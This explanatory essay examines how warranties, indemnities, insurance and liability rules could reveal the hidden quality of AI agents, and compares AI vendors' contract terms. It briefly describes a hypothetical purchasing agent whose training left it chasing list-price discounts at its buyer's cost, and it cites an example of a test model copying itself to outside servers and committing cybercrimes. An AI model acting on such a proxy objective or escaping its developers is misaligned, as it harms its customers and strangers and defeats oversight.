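# Warranties, indemnities and insurance as guarantees of the quality of AI systems

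## What a guarantee needs in order to work

A guarantee of quality is a promise to pay, or to put things right, if a product turns out worse than its seller claimed. Washing machines come with warranties, builders carry insurance, and software companies agree to defend their customers against patent suits. A guarantee compensates the buyer of a bad product. It also gives buyers a reason to think the product is good before they buy it, since a seller who expected to pay out often would hesitate to offer one. This second effect matters a good deal for artificial intelligence (AI), because buyers can see so little of what they are buying.

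A wholesaler might pay $200,000 a year for an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by itself. The agent compares suppliers, orders stock and pays invoices, and it has access to the company's email, contracts and bank account. The wholesaler can watch a demonstration and read test scores, but it cannot inspect the agent to find out how it will behave with a supplier it has not been tested on.

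Hidden quality of this kind can shrink a market or close it. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains how, using used cars. In its example, the cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values the same car at one and a half times that, so for every car there is a price that would leave both sides better off. But buyers cannot tell one car from another. At a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth 1 or less to them will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5. Buyers value that at 0.75 and will not pay 1 for it. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the best remaining cars leave as well. At every price, the average car on offer is worth less to buyers than the price, so nobody trades. Akerlof listed several institutions that counteract the problem, including brand names and licences. The first he named was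 guarantees, which move the risk of bad quality from the buyer to the seller.

In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) studied buyers in such a market, with AI systems in place of cars. They gave 330 people thirty decisions each (whether a hotel review was genuine, whether to approve a loan, whether a patch of skin showed cancer), which participants could make themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones about 15%. Without information about individual systems, participants delegated too little when three of the ten were bad and too much when nine were, and they learned little over the thirty rounds. An accuracy label helped, but a third of the bad systems also carried a high-accuracy label. One in eight of the systems with that label was therefore bad when the pool contained three bad systems, and three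 in four were bad when it contained nine. With nine bad systems, the label no longer raised participants' earnings by a statistically significant amount.

The researchers fixed the price and simulated the sellers, so the experiment does not test whether good vendors leave the market. It does show the weakness of a label that a bad product can carry as easily as a good one. A promise to pay is harder for the seller of a bad product to copy, because that seller has to honour it more often. The next section formally addresses how much harder it must be to copy before buyers can rely on it.

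### Four ways to make someone pay

| Instrument | Who must pay | To whom | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty | The seller | The buyer | A product that falls short of a stated standard |
| Indemnity | One party to a contract, here usually the vendor | The other party | Losses from specified claims, such as a copyright suit against the customer |
| Liability imposed by law | Whoever the law holds responsible for the harm | The injured person, who may be a stranger | Harm that the law requires the injurer to make good |
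| Insurance | An insurer, in return for a premium | The policyholder, or someone with a claim against the policyholder | Losses that the policy covers, up to a limit |

In the wholesaler's case, a warranty might pay if the agent orders the wrong stock more often than the contract allows. An indemnity might pay if the agent puts a photographer's picture in the catalogue and the photographer sues the wholesaler. Suppose the agent, while collecting prices, sends a stranger's online shop so many requests that it goes offline. The shopkeeper has signed no contract and must rely on tort, the law of accidents. An insurer may cover any of these payments for whichever party bought a policy.

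Warranties, indemnities and insurance are all bonds on quality, meaning promises that cost the promisor money if the product turns out bad. Liability binds an injurer whether or not he promised anything. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) describes its two main forms. Strict liability makes an injurer pay for any accident he causes, while the negligence rule makes him pay only if he took less care than the courts require. Both attach a financial cost to failure, and in that respect they affect a vendor much as a bond does.

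Insurance differs from the other bonds because the promisor did not make the product. An insured vendor may take less care because someone else bears the loss, which economists call moral hazard. In Shavell's model, the problem disappears if the insurer can observe the vendor's care and set the premium accordingly. If the insurer cannot, the vendor will normally buy only partial cover, and bearing the rest of the loss gives it some reason to take care. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers can help a firm signal quality through warranties and certifications, since they are outsiders with money at stake in judging the product correctly. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has an interest in the answer, though the company did not fund the article. The argument is sound if the insurer has actually examined the product.

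### Whose loss the buyer pays to avoid

A bad AI system can hurt the firm that bought it, as well as people who neither bought nor used it. Economists treat harm to the buyer as the easier problem, because buyers will pay more for a safer product even if no law makes the seller liable. Harm to third parties affects the bargain only to the extent that it could lead to a claim against the buyer.

Hay and Spier (2003), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, model this. An accident costs the buyer *h* and outsiders *d*. In deciding how much safety to pay for, the buyer counts *h* plus whatever part of *d* the law will make the buyer pay, which cannot exceed what the buyer owns. To use invented figures, suppose the wholesaler's agent has a 1% chance each year of a failure that costs the wholesaler $200,000 and outsiders $5 million. A safeguard that removed this risk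 would be worth $52,000 a year to everyone combined. It would be worth $2,000 to a wholesaler that nobody can sue, and $12,000 to one that is liable for the whole harm but has only $1 million to pay claims. If the safeguard costs the vendor $20,000 a year, neither wholesaler will buy it. The model assumes that buyers can see exactly how safe the product is, so hidden quality is a further problem.

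An obvious remedy is to make the manufacturer pay whatever the buyer cannot. Hay and Spier find that this is the best strict liability rule when buyers are penniless and alike, but that it can backfire when some buyers are more dangerous than others. In their example, a product costs $10 to make, and 1% of buyers will each cause $300 of harm with it. The manufacturer's liability adds $3 to the price for everyone, making it $13. The harmless 99% value the product at only $12.99, so they don't buy it. Only the harmful buyers are left, and the price rises to $310. The used-car market can unravel in a similar way, except that here the hidden quality is the buyer's. Customers have to pay for a guarantee that protects strangers through the price of the product, and careful customers may refuse to pay for the harm that careless ones cause.

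Trout divides AI accidents the same way. A customer suffers when a coding agent it bought from another firm introduces a bug that shuts down a core platform, while a third party suffers when a model reproduces copyrighted material. In Trout's most extreme example, a model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it. That model has no customer yet, so nobody could have asked for a guarantee when buying it.

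### Output, conduct and objective

What a guarantee promises also depends on what can be wrong with the system. The simplest fault is an output that is false or useless. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) describes a planning agent that hires a second agent from a registry to summarise the indemnification clauses in a contract. The second agent runs on a smaller, cheaper model and returns a well-organised but wrong summary, because the model does not reliably track which party indemnifies which.

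Harmful conduct is an action that does damage, like the flood of requests that took down the stranger's shop. An agent can do this kind of damage without writing anything false.

A system has goal-level misalignment if its objectives differ from those its developer or user intended, even if its behaviour has not yet shown it. Suppose the vendor trained the purchasing agent by rewarding savings against suppliers' list prices. The wholesaler wants cheap stock, but the training may have produced an agent that seeks large discounts from list price. As long as suppliers don't inflate their list prices, both aims lead to the same orders and the agent passes every test. Then one supplier doubles its list prices and offers 40% off, and the agent moves its orders there, although the wholesaler now pays a fifth more than before. The agent was already misaligned during the months when its orders were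 good. Conversely, an agent with the intended objective can still produce a bad summary or crash a website through lack of skill.

The seller in Akerlof's used-car model knows the quality of the car, but an AI developer may know no more than the buyer about the objective that training produced. In Akerlof's model, the damage comes from unequal knowledge, so two sides with the same estimate of quality go on trading. A market in AI agents could therefore thrive while neither vendors nor customers knew whether the agents' objectives were right. A vendor's promise would still move the risk to the vendor, but it could give the buyer evidence only of what the vendor believes.

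### The four requirements

A guarantee works only if the event that triggers it can be verified, the payout is large enough to matter, the payer can pay, and both the claimant and a court survive the loss. The following sections test the promises made about AI systems against these requirements.

The trigger is the event that must be proved before the guarantee pays. It is verifiable only if a claimant can prove it to a court, an arbitrator or a claims adjuster; it is not enough for the wholesaler to have noticed it. Shavell points out that what must be proved depends heavily on the liability rule. Under strict liability a court needs to observe only the harm, whereas under negligence it must also determine how much care was appropriate and how much the injurer took. The negligence standard therefore leaves out precautions the court cannot observe, such as how often a driver checks the rear-view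 mirror. Late orders and crashed websites leave records that an adjuster can read, but a wrong objective may leave none until the system's conduct reveals it. This is one reason a contract about an AI system's goals tends to be incomplete, in the economists' sense that it omits what the parties cannot specify or prove.

The payout must be large enough to give the vendor a reason to prevent failures and the customer a reason to claim. A vendor will spend money on a precaution only if it costs less than it saves in expected payouts. Suppose extra testing would cut the chance of a $2 million failure from 5% to 1%. The testing is worth $80,000 to a vendor that must pay the whole loss, but only $8,000 if the contract caps the payout at the $200,000 annual fee. Similarly, a customer will sue only if the expected payout exceeds the cost of suing. Shavell gives an example in which suing over a harm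 of 100 costs 200, and a precaution costing 1 would cut the chance of harm from 100% to 1%. Victims don't sue because they would lose money, so injurers don't take the precaution and the harm always occurs.

A guarantee gives little protection if the party that made it cannot pay. Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could order. Trout notes that large firms, as well as individuals, can be judgment-proof, although for a firm with considerable assets this matters only in a large catastrophe. Insurance can help by turning a remote loss into a premium that the firm pays now. But a firm that is effectively immune to the loss has no reason of its own to buy insurance.

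Finally, a guarantee needs someone to make a claim and an institution to hear and enforce it. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, counted the chance that an injurer never faces suit among the main considerations in choosing between liability and regulation. Injurers usually escape suit for ordinary reasons, such as when the victims are scattered or nobody can trace the cause. Trout's idealised baseline assumes that courts work properly, which few people would question for oil spills and plane crashes. These models don't cover a terminal failure, after which no claimant, court or payer remains to settle the loss.

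The vendor's expected cost from a guarantee is *p* × *v* × *s* × the smaller of *D* and *A*, where *p* is the chance that the product fails, *v* the chance that a claimant can then prove the trigger, *s* the chance that a claimant and a court are still there, *D* the promised payout and *A* the payer's assets. Suppose the chance of failure is 10%, the chance of proof is 50%, a claimant and a court are certain to be there, the promised payout is $1 million and the payer has $300,000. The vendor's expected cost is then $15,000, while the buyer's expected loss is $100,000 if the failure costs the full $1 million. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) describes the same effect in liability, where injurers have less incentive to reduce risk if they might not be sued or might be unable to pay. If *v*, *s* or the payable amount is zero, the promise costs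 the vendor nothing however bad the product is, so the vendor of a bad agent can make it as freely as the vendor of a good one.

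## How a warranty can reveal hidden quality

Suppose two vendors each offer the wholesaler a purchasing agent. The first vendor's agents fail one customer in fifty and the second's fail one in five, but the wholesaler cannot tell the vendors apart. If both promise to pay for failures, the second vendor must expect to pay ten times as often. It might still make the promise, because being mistaken for the first vendor would let it charge much more. The wholesaler can infer quality from the warranty only if the extra payouts would cost the second vendor at least as much as it would gain from the higher price.

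In 1977, Michael Spence modelled how warranties can reveal quality in a market with many competing sellers whose production costs depend on quality. Firms with better products offer larger warranties, and buyers who know this can infer a product's quality from its warranty. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) contrasts Spence's model with one that has a single seller, whose customers buy from it only once. Such a seller has the strongest motive to mislead, since it has no repeat business to lose.

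Grossman began with claims that anyone can check after the sale. In his example, a box holds between zero and 100 apples, and only the seller knows how many. If the seller promises at least six, a sensible buyer assumes there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If the seller promises nothing, the buyer assumes the box is empty. Every seller therefore does best to state the true number. The argument applies to a claim about a diamond's weight, which a third party can measure, but not to a promise that a product will make the buyer happy.

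Quality is often hard to check directly, but a warranty can cover a consequence of it that anyone can check. It is much easier for a buyer to prove that a car broke down than that the factory built it badly. If badly built cars break down more often, a warranty against breakdowns can stand in for a guarantee of good construction. The wholesaler could likewise ask for a warranty against late or wrong orders, without knowing how the vendor trained the agent.

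### How large the payout must be

Suppose an agent that works is worth 100 to the buyer, and a failure costs the buyer *L* = 100. Good agents fail with probability *f*<sub>G</sub> = 2% and bad ones with probability *f*<sub>B</sub> = 20%. The warranty promises *w* for each failure the buyer can prove, but the seller can pay no more than its assets, which are again *A*. If buyers can prove a share *q* of failures (the *v* of the previous section), they receive on average *x* = *q* × min(*w*, *A*) per failure, where min means the smaller of the two.

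A buyer who believes the seller is good will pay up to 100 − *f*<sub>G</sub> × (*L* − *x*), which is the value of a working agent minus the expected loss that the warranty leaves uncovered. A bad seller that copies the offer charges this price too, but its expected payout is *f*<sub>B</sub> × *x*. If it instead sells its agent openly as a bad one, without a warranty, it earns 100 − *f*<sub>B</sub> × *L*, or 80. Subtracting the second income from the first gives

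gain from imitation = (*f*<sub>B</sub> − *f*<sub>G</sub>) × (*L* − *x*).

Bad agents fail more often than good ones, so the first bracket is positive. The gain disappears only if *x* is at least as large as *L*, that is, if

*q* × min(*w*, *A*) ≥ *L*.

The failure rates affect how much a bad seller gains by imitating a good one, but not the payout needed to stop it. That payout has to match the buyer's whole loss, whether the bad agent is slightly or far worse than the good one. The table shows the formula applied to several warranties from sellers with ample assets.

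| Payout after a proven failure | Share of failures the buyer can prove | Price if buyers think the seller is good | Bad seller's expected payout | Bad seller's income from imitating (80 if honest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | All | 98.6 | 6 | 92.6 |
| 100 | Half | 99 | 10 | 89 |
| 100 | All | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 200 | Half | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Any amount | None | 98 | 0 | 98 |

The warranty that pays 30 costs a bad seller 6 and a good seller 0.6, but the bad seller still gains by offering it. Buyers will pay 18 more for the agent itself if they believe the seller is good, while the bad seller's payouts are only 5.4 higher than a good seller's. If buyers can't prove their claims, the bad seller pays out nothing and keeps the whole 18.

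At a payout of exactly 100, the bad seller is indifferent between imitating and being honest. A payout of 110 would leave it with 78.2 if it imitated, so it would stop. Grossman noticed, however, that at a payout of 100 the buyer is fully covered and doesn't care how often the product fails. Good and bad sellers can therefore both offer full cover at a price of 100, and buyers can't tell them apart by the contract. The good seller still earns more, keeping 98 of the 100 while the bad one keeps 80.

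In Grossman's model, an offer of less than full cover reveals that a seller is bad. Suppose a seller that could have offered full cover at 100 instead offers cover of 30 at 98.6. A good seller would earn 98 from either contract, but a bad one would raise its income from 80 to 92.6. Buyers who think this through conclude that the seller is bad and reject the offer. Grossman's buyers are also risk-averse, meaning they will pay extra to avoid uncertainty, so a good seller would earn less by leaving them with part of the risk.

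The condition above assumes instead that both sides are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average outcomes. It also assumes that good and bad agents cost the same to make. If a good agent cost over 18 more, no vendor would choose to build one, and buyers would be no worse off, because the lower failure rate is worth only 18 to them. Each vendor must also know its own failure rate, which an AI developer may not if the failures come from objectives it cannot observe.

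Spence also assumed that every buyer with a valid claim makes it. Golding (1982) drops this assumption in *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality*, a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission. In Golding's model, a firm improves its product until the next improvement would cost as much as it saves in payouts. That saving depends on the payout multiplied by the share of buyers who claim, so a firm that sold only to people who never claim would save nothing by improving and would let quality fall to zero. These buyers are better off buying the same product as people who do claim, even though they pay for a warranty they won't use.

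So *q* must include only the failures that buyers can prove and bother to claim for. Golding let firms choose how long customers must spend to get a payment, and found that firms have no incentive to minimize that time. A vendor can offer a large payout but make it nearly worthless as a signal by making claims tedious.

### Why real warranties stop short of full cover

Few sellers offer close to full cover, but this does not necessarily mean they are hiding something, because the customer's behaviour often affects whether a product fails. Suppose that careless use of the purchasing agent, such as giving it a bank account with no spending limit, raises its failure rate by ten percentage points, and that taking care costs the wholesaler 5. Care is worthwhile because it prevents an average loss of 10, but a wholesaler with full cover would spend the 5 and get nothing back. It will take care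 only if it bears at least half of any loss, so the warranty can pay at most 50, which is less than the minimum of 100 needed to keep out a bad seller.

Economists use the term double moral hazard for cases where buyers cannot see how well the seller made the product and the seller cannot see how carefully buyers use it. In *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard*, Cooper and Ross (1985) used this problem to explain why warranties provide incomplete insurance, since sharing the loss gives each side some reason to take care. In *An Intertemporal Model of Warranties*, Cooper and Ross (1988) used a two-period version to address why cover usually shrinks over time and why most warranties expire long before the product wears out.

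Buyers' carelessness also limits how far a seller can raise payouts to make up for failures that are hard to prove. If buyers can prove only half of them, the condition requires a payout of 200 on a loss of 100, so a customer with good evidence would profit from a failure. Lutz and Dybvig (1989), in *Warranties, Durability, and Maintenance*, found the same problem in a model where the buyer maintains the product over time. A very high warranty for a very short period would give both sides the right incentives, except that the buyer might abuse the product to collect.

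A good seller may still be able to show its quality with a small warranty if it also charges a low price. The condition derived above doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the good seller charges as much as buyers would pay. *Warranties as Signals Under Consumer Moral Hazard* (Lutz, 1988) added to Grossman's model a buyer whose effort neither the seller nor any third party can observe, and the version published in 1989 shows that this combination can signal high quality.

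The example of the purchasing agents shows roughly how a lower price can help reveal quality, even without Lutz's treatment of maintenance. If the good vendor offers cover of 30 at a price of 86, a bad vendor that copies the offer earns 80, no more than it would by being honest. The good vendor earns 85.4, which is more than it would earn by selling as a bad vendor but 12.6 less than it would have earned with full cover. This method doesn't work if buyers can't prove any failures. The price would then have to fall to 80 before the bad vendor stopped gaining by copying the offer, and at 80 the good vendor earns nothing extra for its quality.

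Insurance bought elsewhere can shrink warranties further. *Why Do We Observe Minimal Warranties?* considers buyers who all dislike risk and would therefore seem to want generous cover. It attributes their small warranties to buyers' carelessness and to competition from independent insurers. A customer who buys extra cover from an insurer has less reason to look after the product, so the manufacturer pays more claims under its own warranty.

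George Priest argued in 1981 that a warranty divides responsibility for keeping a product useful, an explanation that doesn't rely on signalling. The manufacturer takes on the repairs and risks that it can handle more cheaply, and the exclusions leave the customer with those that the customer can prevent or insure against more cheaply. An exclusion for rust, for example, might mean only that owners can keep a machine dry more easily than its maker can make it rustproof.

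How a buyer should interpret a warranty's exclusions depends on whether signalling or Priest's theory is right. If warranties are signals, the wholesaler should be wary of a vendor that excludes losses from unusual orders, since a vendor with a better agent would have covered them. If Priest is right, the wholesaler should consider who could prevent the excluded losses more cheaply. It then needn't worry about an exclusion for passwords that its own staff give away, but it should worry about one for mistakes that only the vendor could have corrected, because Priest's theory doesn't explain such an exclusion.

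### Evidence from appliances, cars and servers

If warranties signal quality as Spence described, more reliable products should carry better warranties. Wiener's *Are Warranties Accurate Signals of Product Reliability?* (1985) found that warranty terms correlated with reliability ratings from *Consumer Reports*, an American product-testing magazine, for several classes of consumer goods. Kelly reported a similar relationship in 1988. But other studies, by Bryant and Gerner and by Priest, did not support the idea that warranties are accurate signals.

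Later researchers tried to separate the possible reasons for offering a warranty. Lázár (2014), in *Quantifying the Economic Value of Warranties*, surveys this work and describes four main theories:

- Warranties insure buyers who dislike risk.
- They sort buyers, because a seller can charge cautious customers more for longer cover.
- They signal quality that the seller already knows.
- They give the seller an incentive to improve quality.

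Chu and Chintagunta (2011), in *An empirical test of warranty theories*, tested all four theories on the American markets for computer servers and cars. They had no direct measure of how much a household dislikes risk, so for cars they related warranty length to household characteristics such as age and income, which earlier research had linked to attitudes to risk. To test the incentive theory, they checked whether better products had followed longer warranties. According to Lázár, they found evidence for the insurance and sorting theories but none for the signalling or incentive theories.

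Two features of the server market make the result for servers less surprising. *Quantifying the Economic Value of Warranties in the U.S. Server Market* (Chu and Chintagunta, 2009), an earlier study by the same economists, divided the value of server warranties into insurance and price discrimination (the sorting in the list above). It left out signalling because rival manufacturers offered warranties of similar length. Lázár adds that companies buying servers usually employ experts who know how the main components perform, so there is less hidden quality to signal.

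Similar warranties across a market are evidence against Spence's model, in which better firms offer more generous warranties. They are less of a problem for Grossman's model, in which sellers of every quality offer the same contract. But in Grossman's model that contract gives full cover, and real sellers don't all offer that. Neither model in its original form fits the servers well, and the insurance and sorting theories fit them better.

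Choi and Ishii, whose work Lázár also surveys, estimated how American car buyers value an extra year of cover on the engine and transmission. They concluded that buyers' choices owed more to signalling than to dislike of risk. In their comparisons, Hyundai offered two more years than the more established Honda among small and medium cars, and Lexus offered two more than the more established BMW among luxury cars. They also used their estimates to work out how many extra years a manufacturer would need to offer to make up for a weaker reputation.

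This finding and Chu and Chintagunta's can both be right. Choi and Ishii measured whether buyers treat a long warranty as a sign of quality, whereas the 2011 study looked for a link between warranties and quality itself. Buyers may see a long warranty as a sign of quality when it isn't one. *Warranty signalling and reputation* (2001) models a market in which buyers know less about a newcomer's reliability than about an established product's, and the newcomer may offer the longer warranty even though its product is less reliable. The same could happen with a new vendor's agent, so the wholesaler shouldn't take a long warranty as proof that the agent is better than an older rival's.

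### Warranties against being hacked

Security software is the closest precedent for AI agents, because its buyers also struggle to judge quality and a failure can cost far more than the product. In 2014 the security company WhiteHat promised to refund the fees of any customer that was hacked and to pay the first $250,000 of its breach-related costs. *Lemons and Liability* (Woods, 2023) traces fourteen such warranties from 2014 to 2023, by which time the highest advertised limits had reached $5 million. Jeremiah Grossman, who presented WhiteHat's warranty, argued that guarantees could drive out "snake oil", the industry's name for security products that don't work.

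In *Cyber warranties* (2020), Woods and Moore read the warranty terms for fifteen security products. Ten warranties promised only to repair or replace defective hardware or software, so a customer whose firewall let in an attacker might get a new firewall but no payment for the damage. Of the other five, four covered costs such as notifying customers and hiring investigators after an attack, and one covered only ransom payments. None of the fifteen covered regulatory fines or claims by third parties.

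Limits ranged from $10,000 to $5 million, depending on the buyer's size, and some warranties could pay much less than their advertised limit. One vendor's $1 million warranty had an alternative limit of $1,000 per protected device. If the lower limit applies, a firm with 200 devices can recover at most $200,000, which is 10% of the loss from a $2 million breach. That is well below the 30% that failed to keep out the bad seller in the example above.

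Customers also had to meet conditions. Most contracts included vague ones, such as proper maintenance, which leave room for dispute after a breach. A few were precise. One vendor required a new security analysis whenever the customer changed the software under warranty, and another required the customer to give up the ability to change the product's settings. Vendors with precise conditions tended to offer higher limits, as one would expect from double moral hazard, since a vendor that controls how customers use its product can promise more.

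The exclusions varied even more:

- A back-up company excluded breaches caused by weak or stolen passwords.
- A company that checks source code for flaws paid only if attackers exploited a flaw that was already publicly known.
- A monitoring company paid only for attacks by an "advanced persistent threat", a term for skilled and persistent attackers who are often backed by a state.

Priest's theory accounts for the first exclusion, because customers choose and guard their own passwords. The second protects the code checker from paying for flaws nobody had yet discovered. Neither reason applies to the third exclusion. The monitoring company's warranty did not cover ordinary attacks, even though, as Woods and Moore point out, these should be easier to detect than sophisticated ones.

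Proving what caused a breach is another obstacle. An attack may pass through several companies' products, and Woods notes that investigators do not consistently identify one root cause, partly because the legal system gives firms reasons to obscure it. Vendors responded by listing the specific events they would pay for. Claims for listed events are easier to prove, but many real failures are not on the list, so the warranty pays nothing for them.

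Woods also tested whether the warranties signalled quality, using 13,600 customer ratings of 31 products that protect laptops, servers and similar devices. The five products with a warranty averaged 4.81 stars out of five, against 4.46 for the rest, a statistically significant difference. Signalling theory predicts a difference in this direction, but the evidence is weaker than the number of ratings suggests. With only five products under warranty, a few popular ones with good customer service could account for the gap. Ratings are also a poor measure of protection, because customers may never learn how many attacks a product missed. Woods was working for Coalition, which sells cyber insurance.

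Payout records would be better evidence, but they are easy to misread. In 2022 the head of CrowdStrike, a security company, announced that it had not paid a claim on its $1 million warranty in the four years since introducing it. Coalition, whose insurance covers some of the same losses, called this proof that such warranties are largely marketing. But a record without payouts could result from an excellent product, a poor product whose warranty covers very little, or customers who don't claim. To tell which, a buyer would need to know how many customers suffered breaches and why the company did not pay them.

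Woods and Moore concluded that most of the warranties moved too little risk to the vendors to solve the market's problem with hidden quality. Customers could not easily compare the warranties either, because their conditions and exclusions differed so much. In the theory Woods and Simpson present in *Cyber-Warranties as a Quality Signal for Information Security Products*, the signal depends on price as well as cover. Woods and Moore did not collect prices, so they could not rule out that a vendor with an ineffective product had charged enough to pay for its warranty.

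They did see one real benefit. A vendor that has to define what it will pay for finds it harder to exaggerate what its product can do. This is close to Grossman's example of the box of apples. A customer who reads the code-checking company's contract learns that the company guarantees only that it will find known flaws, not new ones, whatever its advertisements suggest. Even this modest disclosure remained rare. Woods found no security warranties on software outside the security industry, although attackers exploit that software too.

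## What AI vendors' terms refuse to promise

The big AI developers promise less about how well their products work than those security companies did. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI (formerly xAI, the developer of the Grok models) sell access to their models "as is", meaning customers accept any faults the models have. None of the three promises that a model's output will be accurate.

Consumers and businesses sign different contracts. The table compares OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) for individuals and its standard business agreement of May 2025 with Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and *Commercial Terms of Service*.

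| Terms | Promise about performance | Cap on damages | Excluded losses | What the customer must check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumer | None | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | Indirect losses, including lost profits and data | Whether each output is accurate and suitable |
| OpenAI, business | The service will materially match its documentation | 12 months' payments | Indirect losses, including lost profits | Whether output is accurate and suitable |
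| Anthropic, consumer | None | 6 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | Direct and indirect losses | Whether outputs and the system's actions are accurate |
| Anthropic, business | None | 12 months' fees | Indirect losses, including lost revenue, lost data and the cost of a replacement | Whether outputs suit the purpose; the customer must also warn its own users to check facts |

A new version of OpenAI's business agreement took effect on 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, quotes a passage from it that contains the same exclusion of indirect losses. The site's machine-written summary gives the same cap.

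Liability caps for consumers are low. Someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, and a free user at most $100 from either. Anthropic's consumer terms also exclude all damages, so the company's cap matters only where the law doesn't allow the full exclusion.

Developers of open-weight models, who publish a model's files for anyone to run, usually promise nothing. DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025 under the MIT licence, and Alibaba released its Qwen3 models the same year under the Apache License 2.0. Both are standard software licences that disclaim all warranties and nearly all liability. The Apache licence lets anyone who redistributes the software sell a warranty on it, at their own risk. A company that hosts Qwen3 for the wholesaler could therefore guarantee the model's work even though Alibaba does not.

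### A promise to match the documentation

OpenAI promises businesses that its service will work as its documentation describes. If the documentation states that the purchasing agent can open PDF invoices and it can't, OpenAI has broken that promise. If the agent opens an invoice but misreads the total, OpenAI probably hasn't broken it, because the same agreement contains no guarantee that content will be accurate. The vendor writes the documentation, so it chooses the standard its product must meet.

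The business edition of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) contains a similar warranty. To claim under it, the customer must report the fault within 30 days of discovering it and give any help SpaceXSI reasonably requests to reproduce it. SpaceXSI then chooses whether to try to fix the fault or let the customer cancel for a refund of the unused fees. The customer has no other remedy for breach of this warranty. SpaceXSI also defines the documentation to include later updates, so it may be able to lower the standard after the sale.

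Reproducing a fault can be hard because a language model may answer the same request differently each time. It is harder still for customers who choose SpaceXSI's "zero data retention" setting, under which the company deletes requests and answers within an hour. These customers must keep their own records or they may have no evidence of a fault. This lowers *q*, the previous section's symbol for the share of failures that the buyer can prove.

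The consumer terms deal more directly with agents. Anthropic makes users responsible for all actions that its systems take on their behalf, and warns that those actions may not "operate as you intended". The consumer edition of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) disclaims all liability, as far as the law allows, for actions such as sending messages, changing files and dealing with banks. It makes no claim that these actions will be accurate, safe or legal.

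Priest's theory is that a contract gives each risk to the party that can handle it more cheaply. This justifies some of the vendors' disclaimers, since a lawyer can check a model's draft more cheaply than the vendor can guarantee it. The theory works less well for the wholesaler's agent, which is useful because it places orders without someone reviewing each one. If staff have to check every order, the wholesaler loses most of what it paid for.

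### How "as is" works in US law

US sales law, set out in Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), distinguishes warranties that a seller makes from warranties that the law adds. Every state except Louisiana has adopted Article 2 in some form. A seller makes an express warranty by stating a fact about the goods, describing them or showing a sample, if this becomes part of the basis of the bargain. The seller doesn't have to use the word "warranty", but mere praise doesn't count. "Our agent matches 99% of invoices to the right order" could be an express warranty, but "our agent will transform your business" could not.

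The law adds two implied warranties unless the contract removes them. The warranty of merchantability requires goods from a merchant who deals in them to be fit for their ordinary purposes. The warranty of fitness for a particular purpose applies when the seller has reason to know what the buyer needs the goods for and that the buyer is relying on the seller's judgment. If the wholesaler explained that it sells frozen food and asked the vendor to pick a suitable agent, the vendor would give this warranty too.

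Section 2-316 of the UCC sets out how sellers can exclude both implied warranties. An exclusion of merchantability must use that word and, if written, must be conspicuous. An exclusion of fitness must be in writing and conspicuous. Phrases such as "as is" are enough to exclude all implied warranties, unless the circumstances indicate otherwise. These rules explain why vendors' disclaimers are in capital letters and often include the word "merchantability". Anthropic tells consumers that it uses capitals "to make sure that you see it".

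Express warranties are harder to remove. If a seller makes one and disclaims it in the same contract, a court will try to reconcile the two and will ignore the disclaimer if it can't reasonably do so. But a promise made before the contract may not become part of it. OpenAI, for example, has a clause making its written terms the entire agreement. Courts restrict the use of earlier statements to contradict or add to a final written contract, so a clause like this can exclude what a salesperson said. The wholesaler would be wise to have the 99% figure written into the contract.

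These rules may not apply to hosted AI, because Article 2 covers only goods, meaning movable things. Courts have often treated packaged software as goods, as a federal appeals court did in *Advent Systems v. Unisys* in 1991. But a customer who uses a model over the internet never receives a copy of it, and courts have disagreed about whether such contracts are for goods or services. A service provider normally has to take reasonable care but doesn't warrant the result.

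The uncertainty about whether an AI system is a good or a service matters most if a contract has no terms about quality, since the customer would then have implied warranties for goods but probably not for services. It matters much less under the vendors' actual terms, because either way a valid disclaimer leaves the customer without implied warranties and an express promise binds the vendor.

### Recovering a $20 million loss

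Suppose the wholesaler pays its usual $200,000 a year and the agent's mistakes cost it $20 million. If liability is capped at twelve months' fees, the wholesaler can recover at most $200,000, or 1% of the loss. If it pays monthly and the failure comes after the first payment, the cap is about $16,700, or less than 0.1% of the loss. The cap depends on the price of the service, but a cheap agent with access to a bank account can do as much damage as an expensive one.

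Excluding indirect losses can reduce the payment further. For a breach of warranty, the direct loss is normally the difference between the product's value as promised and its value as delivered. The main kind of indirect loss is consequential loss, which follows from the fault, such as lost sales or spoiled stock. Section 2-719 of the UCC allows a contract to exclude consequential losses unless doing so would be unconscionable.

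If the agent would have been worth $200,000 as promised but was worth only $50,000 as delivered, the direct loss is $150,000. The other $19.85 million might all be lost sales and spoiled stock. The wholesaler would then recover only the $150,000, which is 0.75% of its loss and below the cap. Under SpaceXSI's warranty it might get only a repair or, if it had paid for the year in advance and cancelled halfway through, a $100,000 refund. Under Anthropic's business terms it would have no warranty claim, because Anthropic made no promise about performance. It could still try to sue for negligence, but Anthropic's terms apply the cap and the exclusions to those claims too.

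Several of the contracts keep the exclusion in force even if a remedy "fails of its essential purpose". This phrase comes from the UCC, which lets buyers seek other remedies if the one in the contract proves worthless, for instance because the seller cannot make the product work. Courts disagree about whether an exclusion of consequential losses survives when that happens, and vendors use this wording to make its survival more likely.

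A payout this small is almost no evidence of quality. By the previous section's formula, paying 1% of the loss reduces a bad vendor's gain from imitating a good one by only 1%.

### When the clauses fail

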